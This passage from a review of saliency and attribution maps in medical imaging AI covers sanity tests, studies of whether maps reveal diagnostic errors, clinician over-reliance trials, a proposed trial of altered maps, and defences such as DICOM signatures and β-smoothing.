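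| SmoothGrad | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Integrated gradients | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, pass |
| XRAI | pass, pass | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, fail |
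| Guided Grad-CAM | fail, fail | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, pass |

Every method failed at least one criterion for each disease. Failing the criteria in the last two columns may not justify rejecting a method, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful maps of them would then differ. Failures in the first two columns are harder to dismiss. XRAI was the only method to beat the fixed picture, but its maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. SmoothGrad, which Repetto and colleagues found the most robust to changes in the image, did even worse in this respect, as its maps of a network with random weights located pneumonia better than its maps of the trained network did.

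Experts outlined findings on Stanford's CheXpert X-rays as a reference, and other radiologists marked the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the benchmark radiologists' marks did, averaged over ten findings, and 66% less often for lung lesions. The maps did worst on small and irregularly shaped findings.

A map can score low against expert markings because the network relied on the wrong area or because the map misrepresented a sound network, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Comparison with expert markings therefore works best as a measure of whether the map can point a clinician to the disease. It provides little evidence that the map reflects the model unless a removal test accompanies it.

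### Whether a plausible map means a correct diagnosis

Clinicians who use the map to accept or reject a finding assume that plausible maps accompany correct results more often than wrong ones. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested that assumption in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ran both on 25,554 other X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked each X-ray for up to 12 findings and made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the positive results were false, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning of errors would have been useful.

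For 520 findings that radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. The radiologists' rate was 88.8%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the DenseNet, because the 520 include findings it missed.

To measure plausibility without expert markings, the researchers calculated how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

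$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total score inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and holds 96% of the score, $E$ is 1.6. A uniform map has an $E$ of 1. The DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had a median $E$ of about 1.6 for both true and false positives.

They then tested how well $E$ separated right from wrong positive results, using an AUC where 0.5 means guessing. For the DenseNet, $E$ scored 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold, did better at every site, scoring 0.61 to 0.69. Adding $E$ to an error detector that already used confidence raised the AUC by at most 0.011 for either network at any site, and lowered it by 0.023 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. At NIH, results with maps concentrated on the chest had been wrong slightly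 more often, so the detector fitted there rated such results as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, they were wrong less often.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Before Grad-CAM drops its negative values, the map $M_c$ for a DenseNet satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c),$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, $z_c$ is the score for the finding before conversion to a probability, and $b_c$ is a constant. The map is the score itself, spread over the image. A confident false positive must therefore come with strong positive values somewhere, and in practice they lay on the chest just as they did for correct results.

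Both networks had passed the weight-randomisation test. Randomising only the final layer's weights brought the correlation between the new and original maps close to zero. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but they still gave no useful warning of errors.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor confidence rather than maps, but $E$ can be the same for a correct map and for one that marks the left lung when the disease is in the right. A radiologist can compare the marked area with what the X-ray shows there, but the study had no human readers and so did not test this. It is strong evidence against trusting a result because the map highlights a plausible area, but weaker evidence against carefully comparing the map with the X-ray.

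### Worse maps for dense breasts

An average hit rate can also hide a group of patients whose maps are worse. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, examined 1,345 mammogram views with cancer, taken from digitised films, using three network designs. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so the patients whose images are harder to read also received less accurate maps. Chance hits do not explain the gap, because a randomly placed point would have hit slightly more often in the dense breasts.

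Much of the difference came from the type of cancer. Calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) were more common in dense breasts (59% against 32%), and the maps located them less well than solid lumps. After Jaheen adjusted for this and other differences between the cases, the gap fell from 14 hits per 100 cancers to about 8, which could be due to chance given the number of tests. But the adjustment may go too far. If dense tissue hides lumps and leaves mainly calcifications for radiologists to find, the type of cancer is part of how density affects the map. Whatever the cause, patients with dense breasts get worse maps, so a buyer also needs the unadjusted figure.

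The misplaced maps were partly due to the networks themselves. Jaheen replaced each cancer in the image with surrounding tissue, recorded how far the malignancy score fell, and compared this with the effect of replacing areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The cancer affected the score less in dense breasts, so some of the misplaced maps may have accurately shown that the network relied on something else.

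A removal test would not have revealed the problem. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the map's highest-ranked pixels lowered the score more than removing its lowest-ranked ones, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point missed the cancer in about half of all views. The test is easy to pass because it compares the highest-ranked pixels only with the lowest-ranked ones, and a map can pass it without showing where the cancer is.

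### Correct diagnoses with misplaced maps

*Clinical Explainability Failure (CEF) & Explainability Failure Ratio (EFR)* (2022) proposes a measure of how often the diagnosis is right but the map does not adequately explain it. This can happen without any tampering. Of the two systems tested for detecting consolidation on chest X-rays, the one that missed more disease had the lower failure ratio.

They take this as a sign that accuracy alone is a poor guide to trustworthiness, but the ratio can also fall because a system misses the difficult cases. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have obvious disease and 30 have subtle disease that a good system can detect. The maps are wrong for 3 of the obvious cases and 15 of the subtle ones. A system that detects all 90 has a failure ratio of 18/90, or 20%. A system that detects only the 60 obvious cases has 3/60, or 5%, although it misses 30 more patients.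 The ratio is therefore meaningful only alongside the system's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects.

Chapagai and colleagues' figures suggest how often a map misses the finding without any tampering. Among the marked findings at Stanford that the DenseNet correctly reported, Grad-CAM's brightest point lay outside the expert's outline 31.3% of the time. For the transformer, the figure was about 85%.

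Tampering can only add to this by moving maps that would otherwise have been in the right place. If $b$ is the ordinary rate of misplaced maps, $a$ the share of images that an attacker alters and $s$ the share of those attacks that succeed, the extra misplaced maps are

$$a\,s\,(1-b).$$

With $b = 0.31$ and an attack that always works, altering 1% of the images would raise the rate of misplaced maps by about 0.7 percentage points. An attacker would have to alter nearly half of all images to add as many misplaced maps as the DenseNet and Grad-CAM produce when no images are altered. A hospital that secured its image files perfectly would still have 31% of its maps misplaced.

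But the two kinds of failure are not equally harmful. Some of the 31% will be harmless, such as a bright point a few millimetres outside the outline, and others may correctly show that the network relied on a chest drain. An attacker can choose the patient and the place, so a single altered map could do more damage than many ordinary misses. The ordinary miss rate matters more when deciding on routine use, but even rare tampering is a concern for a procedure where one wrong location could seriously injure someone.

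### Whether stability tracks clinical relevance

One recent result seems to favour stability as a measure of map quality. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) compared seven measures of map quality on brain MRI scans from two large collections, using eight attribution methods and several network designs. The researchers checked each measure against differences in brain tissue, the volumes of brain regions and the opinions of expert radiologists. Many common measures had almost no relation to this clinical evidence, and some depended more on the network's design than on the quality of the explanation. Only the measure they call robustness did well throughout.

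But their robustness is the agreement between maps from networks trained from different random starting points, which Arun and colleagues call repeatability. This agreement does not measure how a map responds to a small change in the image, so the finding does not support using resistance to noise or attack as a sign of clinical relevance. Clinical relevance also does not show that a map is faithful to the model. XRAI had the highest repeatability in both chest X-ray collections and was also the best at locating disease, which fits the brain MRI result, yet it failed the weight-randomisation test on both.

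Kowsar and colleagues measured how stable maps are when small changes are made to the image, which is the kind of stability that matters for tampering and degradation. They compared their 11 methods on three networks, using everyday photographs and ten collections of small medical images, and found that a method's stability did not predict its faithfulness. The best method overall also depended on the network. SmoothGrad ranked first on a ResNet-50 but eleventh on a vision transformer, where Grad-CAM ranked first.

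The conclusion is plausible, but the benchmark is a weak test of it because the main faithfulness score differed very little between methods. As in Zhang and colleagues' corner experiment, there was almost no variation for stability to correlate with. One stability figure is also doubtful. Occlusion, which hides one block of the image at a time, had a sensitivity of exactly zero on the ResNet-50, meaning that its maps did not change at all when the image did. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its fixed sliding window, but the same window gave 0.47 on the transformer and 0.49 on the third network, so the zero may be an artefact. The chest X-rays provide stronger evidence that stability and faithfulness are separate properties, because SmoothGrad's maps located pneumonia better after the network had lost everything it had learned.

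## Measuring the effect on clinicians

A misleading map harms a patient only if a clinician acts on it, and tests of the map alone can't show how often that would happen. Measuring this requires experiments in which clinicians make decisions with and without maps. Most of these experiments look for over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that the clinician should have rejected. But a misleading map shown with a correct diagnosis can also lead a clinician to reject the diagnosis or to act on the wrong part of the body.

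### Maps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. Their study, published in *JAMA* in 2023, was one of the largest trials of clinicians and AI explanations. According to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports the main outcome as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments.

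The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the AI's ratings and 226 to also see a heat map of the chest X-ray. They asked each clinician to diagnose two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model they had deliberately biased. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The heat maps were genuine. According to the University of Michigan's engineering school, they marked the areas of the X-ray that the model used most.

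Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right. The table shows how far each kind of help moved that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw maps did about 2 points better than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore provides no reliable evidence that the maps protected clinicians against the bias, but it does not rule out a benefit of 7 points, which would be more than half of the loss.

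The result is still discouraging because the maps showed the fault. In patients over 80, the biased model's map highlighted signs of low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. A clinician who understood the highlighting had good reason to reject the rating. Jabbour interprets this to mean that clinicians have to understand both what a map is meant to convey and what the particular map shows.

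In this trial, the biased model gave a wrong rating with an accurate map. The trial did not test a prediction-preserving change, which leaves the diagnosis correct but makes the map false. Even if clinicians overlooked the warning in an accurate map, it doesn't follow that false maps would do little harm, because these clinicians could choose a diagnosis from the history, the laboratory results and the X-ray without using the map at all. Someone who is deciding where to put a needle, or whether there is a second tumour, has more reason to use it. The main outcome would also have missed the harm, because a clinician who looked at the wrong lung and still answered "pneumonia" counted as correct.

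### Following the AI when it is wrong

Wrong AI results can cause far more errors than any attribution map has yet prevented. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan for a possible lung lesion. The first session had no AI. For the other three, the researchers invented AI results and made 12 of them wrong, labelling four X-rays with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal". The table covers only those 12 X-rays.

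| Session | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, to stay on the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, to be deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result on the record, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The rise in missed cancers is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, so five radiologists each read four cancers, for a total of 20 readings per session. One miss in 20 would be 5%, so the 2.7% must be an estimate from the statistical model and not a count. Its confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 16.0%.

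The box seems to have helped, since radiologists missed fewer cancers with it than without it (20.7% against 33.0%). However, the software drew a box only when its result was "abnormal", so the four cancers in question never had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays left the radiologists more energy for the unmarked ones. A simpler explanation is practice, because the session with boxes always came last, when everyone had already read the same X-rays three times. The researchers also chose where the boxes went, so the study didn't test attribution maps themselves.

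Most experiments that did include maps found that the maps made little difference to over-reliance. In the mammography study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when it was incorrect. Their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups, only some of which could open a heat map.

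Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more directly in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. They asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise inherited syndromes in 18 photographs of children's faces, first unaided and then with AI. Eighteen of the geneticists saw only the AI's probabilities, and 13 also saw attribution maps. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21 points without maps and by 20 with them. When it was right, accuracy rose by 19 points without maps and 15 with them, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. When the AI was wrong, the geneticists who saw maps lost more confidence than those who didn't, but they were apparently no better at finding the right answer.

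*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found a similar result, but it is harder to interpret. The study tested maps against a display that retrieves labelled images for the clinician to compare. When the AI was right, radiologists reached 50% accuracy with maps, 60% with the AI's answer alone and 65% with the retrieved images. When it was wrong, accuracy was much lower in every condition. The researchers take this as a sign that clinicians trusted the AI too much, but accuracy on those cases was about as low without AI. The cases were probably harder, as the researchers acknowledge. If so, the drop is not evidence of over-reliance.

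*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, reports that people tend to infer that the AI is correct when a map marks an informative area. This is one reason why maps fail to expose errors, and it means they can make people agree with the AI more often, even when it is wrong, without raising accuracy. The inference is unreliable because wrong results can come with normal-looking maps. For example, the chest X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested marked the chest as strongly for false positives as for true positives.

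### Boxes, text and citations

There are alternatives to attribution maps, and clinicians respond to them differently. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 trial by Prinster and colleagues as evidence that the format of an explanation matters. In that trial, 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians each read eight chest X-ray cases with simulated AI advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw a "local" explanation, a box around the area the advice was based on. The other saw a "global" one, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

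When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether a box is better than no explanation. Radiologists on the research team drew the boxes, so the boxes were more reliable than most attribution maps.

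Prinster and colleagues also report that boxes increased "simple trust" whether the advice was right or wrong, and they warn that boxes could worsen over-reliance. But they calculate simple trust by dividing a physician's agreement with the advice by the seconds spent looking at it. A box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray (19.0 seconds against 22.7 when the advice was correct), so the score would rise even if physicians agreed no more often. The accuracy figures are better evidence, and they show no clear increase in over-reliance.

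In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted about half of the false AI diagnoses across all the displays. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. A box with a written report did best, but 32% of diagnoses were still false and another 20% partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per display, so the ranking may depend on which cases were paired with which display.

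Written explanations can persuade clinicians more than maps do, which can help or harm their decisions. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each judge 80 chest X-rays, all shown with a finding from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They judged 20 X-rays with each of four displays: no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, a short text, or the map and text together. When the AI was wrong, they did 6.2 points worse with text than with maps. They still liked the text best and the maps least, so clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations protect them from the AI's errors. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the study had made the two equally accurate.

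Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about text in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over a plain answer. They conclude that reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. However, GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. That extra correct answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage over a plain answer was also no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

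*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) measured how physicians respond to a language model's answers when they come with citations. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw the model's answer to each question with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

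Seeing support in a citation was dangerous in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians who judged that no citation supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions (92%), while those who saw support in at least one citation kept theirs in only 8 of 23 (35%). Seeing support was useful when the model was right and the physician had been wrong, because the share who switched rose from 34% to 77%.

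A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but cause and effect are uncertain. Nobody randomised how supportive the citations were, and the physicians rated them after seeing the model's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been readier to find support for it. A citation also offers outside evidence for the answer, whereas an attribution map is supposed to describe the model. Chanda and colleagues expect heat maps to influence physicians similarly. That is plausible, since either can make an answer look verified, but their experiment did not test it.

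Kraft and colleagues' experiment is the most encouraging for attribution displays. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings, with help from either a plain AI or one that also displayed attributions, confidence scores and its decision threshold. When the professionals used the AI to check scoring they had already finished, their median performance on individual events was about 30% better with the fuller display than with the plain one, but they also took longer. Because there were so few participants and the fuller display added several kinds of information, it is unclear how much the attributions contributed.

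### Poor explanations beside correct results

Kayser and colleagues come closest to studying the problem of a false map beside a correct diagnosis. They had three radiologists rate how clinically correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7, and divided the explanations into a better and a worse half. They call an explanation "confusing" if the AI is right and the explanation is poor, and "misleading" if the AI is wrong and the explanation is good. This sense of "misleading" is narrower than the usual one.

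When the quality of the map did not match the correctness of the AI, participants were right 4.9 points less often than with no explanation. This is the best available estimate of how much a bad map can reduce accuracy, but it combines two errors: rejecting a correct finding because its map was poor, and accepting a wrong finding because its map was good. An altered map shown with a correct diagnosis risks only the first error. A separate comparison isolates that error better. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, participants were right 6.6 points less often with maps than with text, though part of that gap comes from people's general tendency to agree with text.

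Nobody had altered these maps to make them poor, and a network probably produces its worst maps for its hardest X-rays. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each group with X-rays that had similar explanation ratings but were shown without an explanation, though the two sets of X-rays were not identical. The participants were not specialist radiologists, who might be less easily swayed. They reported only whether a finding was present, so the study could not detect anyone who agreed with the finding but looked in the wrong place.

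Only one experiment with clinicians seems to have altered attributions on purpose, and it used tables of clinical values. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends an insulin dose and lists how much each factor contributed. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their average error was 0.89 units with genuine explanations and 1.01 with the recommended dose alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 on a 10-point scale.

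For another 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the factors without warning the clinicians, so that a patient's weight might get the score that belonged to blood glucose. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors fared worst. This suggests that false attributions can undo the value of a system, but the researchers call the test exploratory. Their measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so the score would fall if the shuffled lists merely made the clinicians less confident, even if every dose stayed the same. Experts had also removed any shuffled item that could have been medically plausible, so the test left out the errors that clinicians are least likely to notice.

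Evidence from outside clinical practice also suggests that bad explanations harm more than good ones help. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students and found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered their accuracy, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having no explanation. *Explanations considered harmful* (2024) tested the combination that matters for altered maps, correct advice with a misleading explanation, but on logical and mathematical reasoning.

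No published trial appears to have tested how clinicians respond to deliberately altered attribution maps shown beside correct imaging diagnoses. Even for ordinary maps, Ud Din and colleagues concluded from 51 studies that attribution methods tend to improve clinicians' opinion of a system but have an unclear effect on their decisions.

### A trial of altered maps

A trial could fill this gap by independently varying whether the map is original or altered and whether the AI is correct or wrong.

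| | Original map | Altered map |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct AI** | How often clinicians accept a sound result and find the disease | How much worse they do when only the map is false |
| **Wrong AI** | How often clinicians reject a wrong result | Whether a false map makes the error easier or harder to spot |

The main question concerns cases in which the AI is correct, but the trial also needs cases in which it is wrong. Otherwise, readers could avoid every diagnostic error by accepting the AI's results without looking at the X-rays, and they would soon learn to do so.

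The altered maps should come from a worst-case search on the product under test that keeps the diagnosis and the displayed percentage steady. The search should aim for maps that mark plausible tissue, such as the opposite lung, because a map that marks an empty corner is too easy to dismiss. Both groups of readers should see the original X-ray, so that only the map can explain a difference in their decisions. A hospital more worried about compression than about attackers can use maps that shifted under its own compression settings.

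Radiologists in the trial should use the map as its written statement of use describes. If they will note an opinion before opening the map in practice, the trial should record both that opinion and the final decision. Recording both also shows how many correct opinions radiologists abandon, the measure that revealed the danger in Chanda and colleagues' study. If they will not note an opinion first in practice, the trial should not require it, because writing down an opinion may make people stick to it and so hide the map's effect.

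Diagnostic accuracy alone is the wrong outcome. It would count a reader as right who agreed that there was a cancer but chose to biopsy healthy tissue that the map had marked. Bernstein and colleagues admit to this gap in their study: when a radiologist correctly asked for a follow-up scan, they could not be certain that the radiologist had noticed the right area. The trial should therefore record three things:

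- *The site chosen.* The reader clicks on the point they would sample or examine first, and the click counts as correct if it falls inside the experts' outline.
- *A second lesion missed.* Some X-rays contain two lesions, and the altered map marks only one. A reader who reports one cancer and stops has the right diagnosis and an incomplete plan.
- *A correct output rejected.* The reader overrules the AI although it is right. Accuracy does register this error, but it mixes it with errors that readers make for other reasons.

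For the main analysis, a reading can count as successful if the reader accepts the correct finding and also clicks inside the outline. Suppose that readers succeed in 75% of readings with original maps, and that a fall to 70% would be serious enough to matter. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two success rates, the number of independent readings for each kind of map is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1875 + 0.21)}{0.05^2} \approx 1250.$$

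The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting the fall if it is real.

Readings by the same person are not independent, because a careful reader does well on most cases. If each reader contributes $m$ readings and $\rho$ is the correlation between readings by the same person, the trial needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many readings as it would if all readings were independent. With 20 cases per reader and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, and the trial needs about 2,430 readings per arm. That requires 122 readers per arm, or 244 in all.

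The assumptions matter a great deal, as the number of readers per arm shows:

| Fall in success rate | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 72% | 331 | 493 |
| 75% to 70% | 122 | 181 |
| 75% to 65% | 32 | 48 |

A small pilot study can estimate the correlation before the researchers commit to the full study. Recruiting 244 readers is ambitious but possible, since Prinster and colleagues recruited slightly fewer and the Michigan team almost twice as many. The AI is right in all 20 cases in the calculation, so each reader also needs about five cases where it is wrong, which would make it right 80% of the time. Kayser and colleagues' participants took about 40 seconds per X-ray with a map, so 25 cases would take only about 17 minutes.

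Five cases per reader are too few to detect small effects. With 122 readers per arm, the trial could detect a change of about 8 percentage points in how often readers reject the AI's answer when it is wrong, if they do so a quarter of the time to begin with. The same limit applies to missed second lesions if only five X-rays have two lesions. If second lesions are the main concern, the trial should include more of these X-rays.

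The study also needs a variety of X-rays. If everyone read the same 20, two or three unusual ones could decide the outcome. If each reader's cases were drawn from a pool of 200, each X-ray would be read about 12 times with each kind of map, which is enough to show whether the harm is general or comes from a handful of images.

The trial would need fewer readers if every reader saw 10 original and 10 altered maps. Each reader would then serve as their own comparison, and about 119 readers would be enough in total under the same assumptions. But a reader who spots one absurd map may distrust the genuine ones that follow. Separate groups have a related problem, because readers who see only false maps may learn to ignore them, and the trial would then underestimate the harm from a single altered map in an otherwise reliable system. Separate groups suit a fault that shifts every patient's map,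 such as a change of compression settings. For tampering that targets individual patients, it would be more realistic to mix a few altered maps into a long series of genuine ones, although that takes more readings.

Readers must not know which maps are false, but the consent form can tell them that the AI and its displays may contain errors. The analysis should include every reader, even those who guess the study's purpose. Bernstein and colleagues could exclude a suspicious reader because every reader went through every session. In a trial with separate groups, altered maps would arouse more suspicion than original ones, so excluding suspicious readers would leave the altered-map group with its most trusting readers.

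If the two groups performed equally well, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3.4 points either side of zero. A hospital could rule out a fall of more than about 3.4 points for readers and cases like those in the trial. It could not rule out a rare but serious error, such as one biopsy in a thousand being taken from the wrong place, because 2,430 readings per arm would contain only two or three such errors.

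## Choosing protections

Instead of rejecting a system whose maps are unstable, a hospital can secure the image files, ask the maker to smooth the maps or retrain the model, or switch the maps off and show clinicians something else. No single measure protects against every way the maps can be corrupted, and some make the maps more stable but less faithful to the model.

### Protecting the image

A digital signature exposes any change made to a file after the scanner signs it. The scanner condenses the pixel values into a short code, called a hash, and signs the hash with a private key. When the file reaches the AI system, software computes the hash again and uses the scanner's public key to check it against the signed one. Changing even one pixel value produces a different hash, so the check detects an alteration however faint it is.

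DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports digital signatures. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) describes a signature by the technician or physician who approves an image, which lets others verify later that the pixels are the ones that person saw. The signature also covers any overlays and annotations in the file, which is useful because someone might edit a saved attribution map instead of the X-ray.

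Few hospitals seem to use signatures. Clunie, who edits the DICOM standard, calls integrity checks such as hashes and signatures "unusual, unnecessary, expensive" in *Medical Image Integrity Issues* (2024), and notes that people usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient. *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, a trade press article in Diagnostic Imaging, quotes an expert who says hospitals can't use most of DICOM's security features because manufacturers have not built them in.

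The rules are also out of date. The 2026 edition still allows two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft revision by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, adds that the current rules rely on a certificate format that most certificate authorities no longer support. DICOM's news page lists a change that would retire outdated algorithms as a candidate for the November 2026 edition, but the larger revision had not yet gone out for public comment. The old hash functions are probably not the weakest point. In published attacks on them, the attacker creates both files so that their hashes match. Someone tampering with an X-ray would have to match the hash of a file that the scanner has already signed, which is much harder.

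Signatures are more likely to fail for mundane reasons. They are optional, so an attacker can delete one, and the AI system has to treat a missing signature as a warning. Harmless processing could also invalidate a signature, because some compressed formats allow software to divide up the pixel data differently without changing the picture (DICOM, 2025). If that happens every day, staff will learn to ignore the warnings. An archive can avoid the problem by following DICOM's bit-preserving rules, which require it to forward every value exactly as it arrived.

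Even a perfect signature doesn't protect against noise or movement in the original scan, because the scanner signs degraded images too. It also doesn't stop an insider who controls the signing system, and Clunie points out that many attacks come from insiders.

Access control is the better place to start, because it also prevents more serious crimes than manipulating an attribution map. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* reports 3,627 DICOM servers that anyone could reach from the internet in November and December 2025. The count comes from a security vendor, and a stranger who can reach a server can't necessarily alter its images, but hospital archives have little reason to be reachable from the internet. Signing images adds the most protection when they leave the hospital, for example on their way to an AI system in the cloud.

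Without signatures, software can still search the pixels for signs of tampering. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of anomaly detection among the existing defences. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a hospital's 100,000 images a year have been tampered with, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,009 images, of which 9 would have been tampered with. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also search for changes that it misses.

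### Smoothing the map

If the image can't be trusted to stay exactly the same, the map can at least be made less sensitive to small changes. β-smoothing, which Dombrowski and colleagues proposed as a remedy for their own attack, leaves the diagnosis alone and changes only the calculation of the map. It replaces each ReLU unit in the network with a rounded version:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

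A smaller $\beta$ gives a gentler bend. The two-region model needs only one ReLU, because $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Replacing that ReLU gives the rounded model $g_\beta$ from earlier. The table shows the gradient maps for the patient with two dense regions, before and after the slight change, and for a patient whose second region is completely clear.

| Smoothing | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) | Map at (1.00, 0) |
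|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| β = 5 | (0.512, 0.488) | (0.488, 0.512) | (0.993, 0.007) |
| β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | (0.731, 0.269) |

With $\beta = 5$, the map hardly moves and marks both dense regions, as a clinician would want. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 makes the map even steadier but puts over a quarter of the colour on healthy lung. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a value around 1 works well for image networks. But the right value depends on the size of the numbers inside each network, so makers have to choose it by testing and should say how they chose it.

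SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, has nearly the same effect as β-smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with one layer, β-smoothing gives the map that SmoothGrad would approach with infinitely many copies and noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution. The standard deviation of this noise is roughly $1.7/\beta$ at the input to the ReLU. They have no proof for deeper networks, but the two methods' maps look alike.

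In the two-region model, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.25 in each region gives an average map of (0.511, 0.489), almost the same as β-smoothing with $\beta = 5$. But the map for each noisy copy puts all the colour on one region, so an average over 50 copies would typically be off by about 0.07, three times the shift that the change in the image causes. A maker can remove most of this variation by using the same noise every time. β-smoothing has no randomness and needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

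Smoothing undid attacks that were not designed to withstand it. When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered $\beta$, the original maps reappeared for all the methods they studied. This suggests that an unusually large difference between the plain map and the smoothed one could be a sign of tampering. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this too, and found that maps from both kinds of smoothing were much harder to manipulate than plain gradient maps, though it was still possible.

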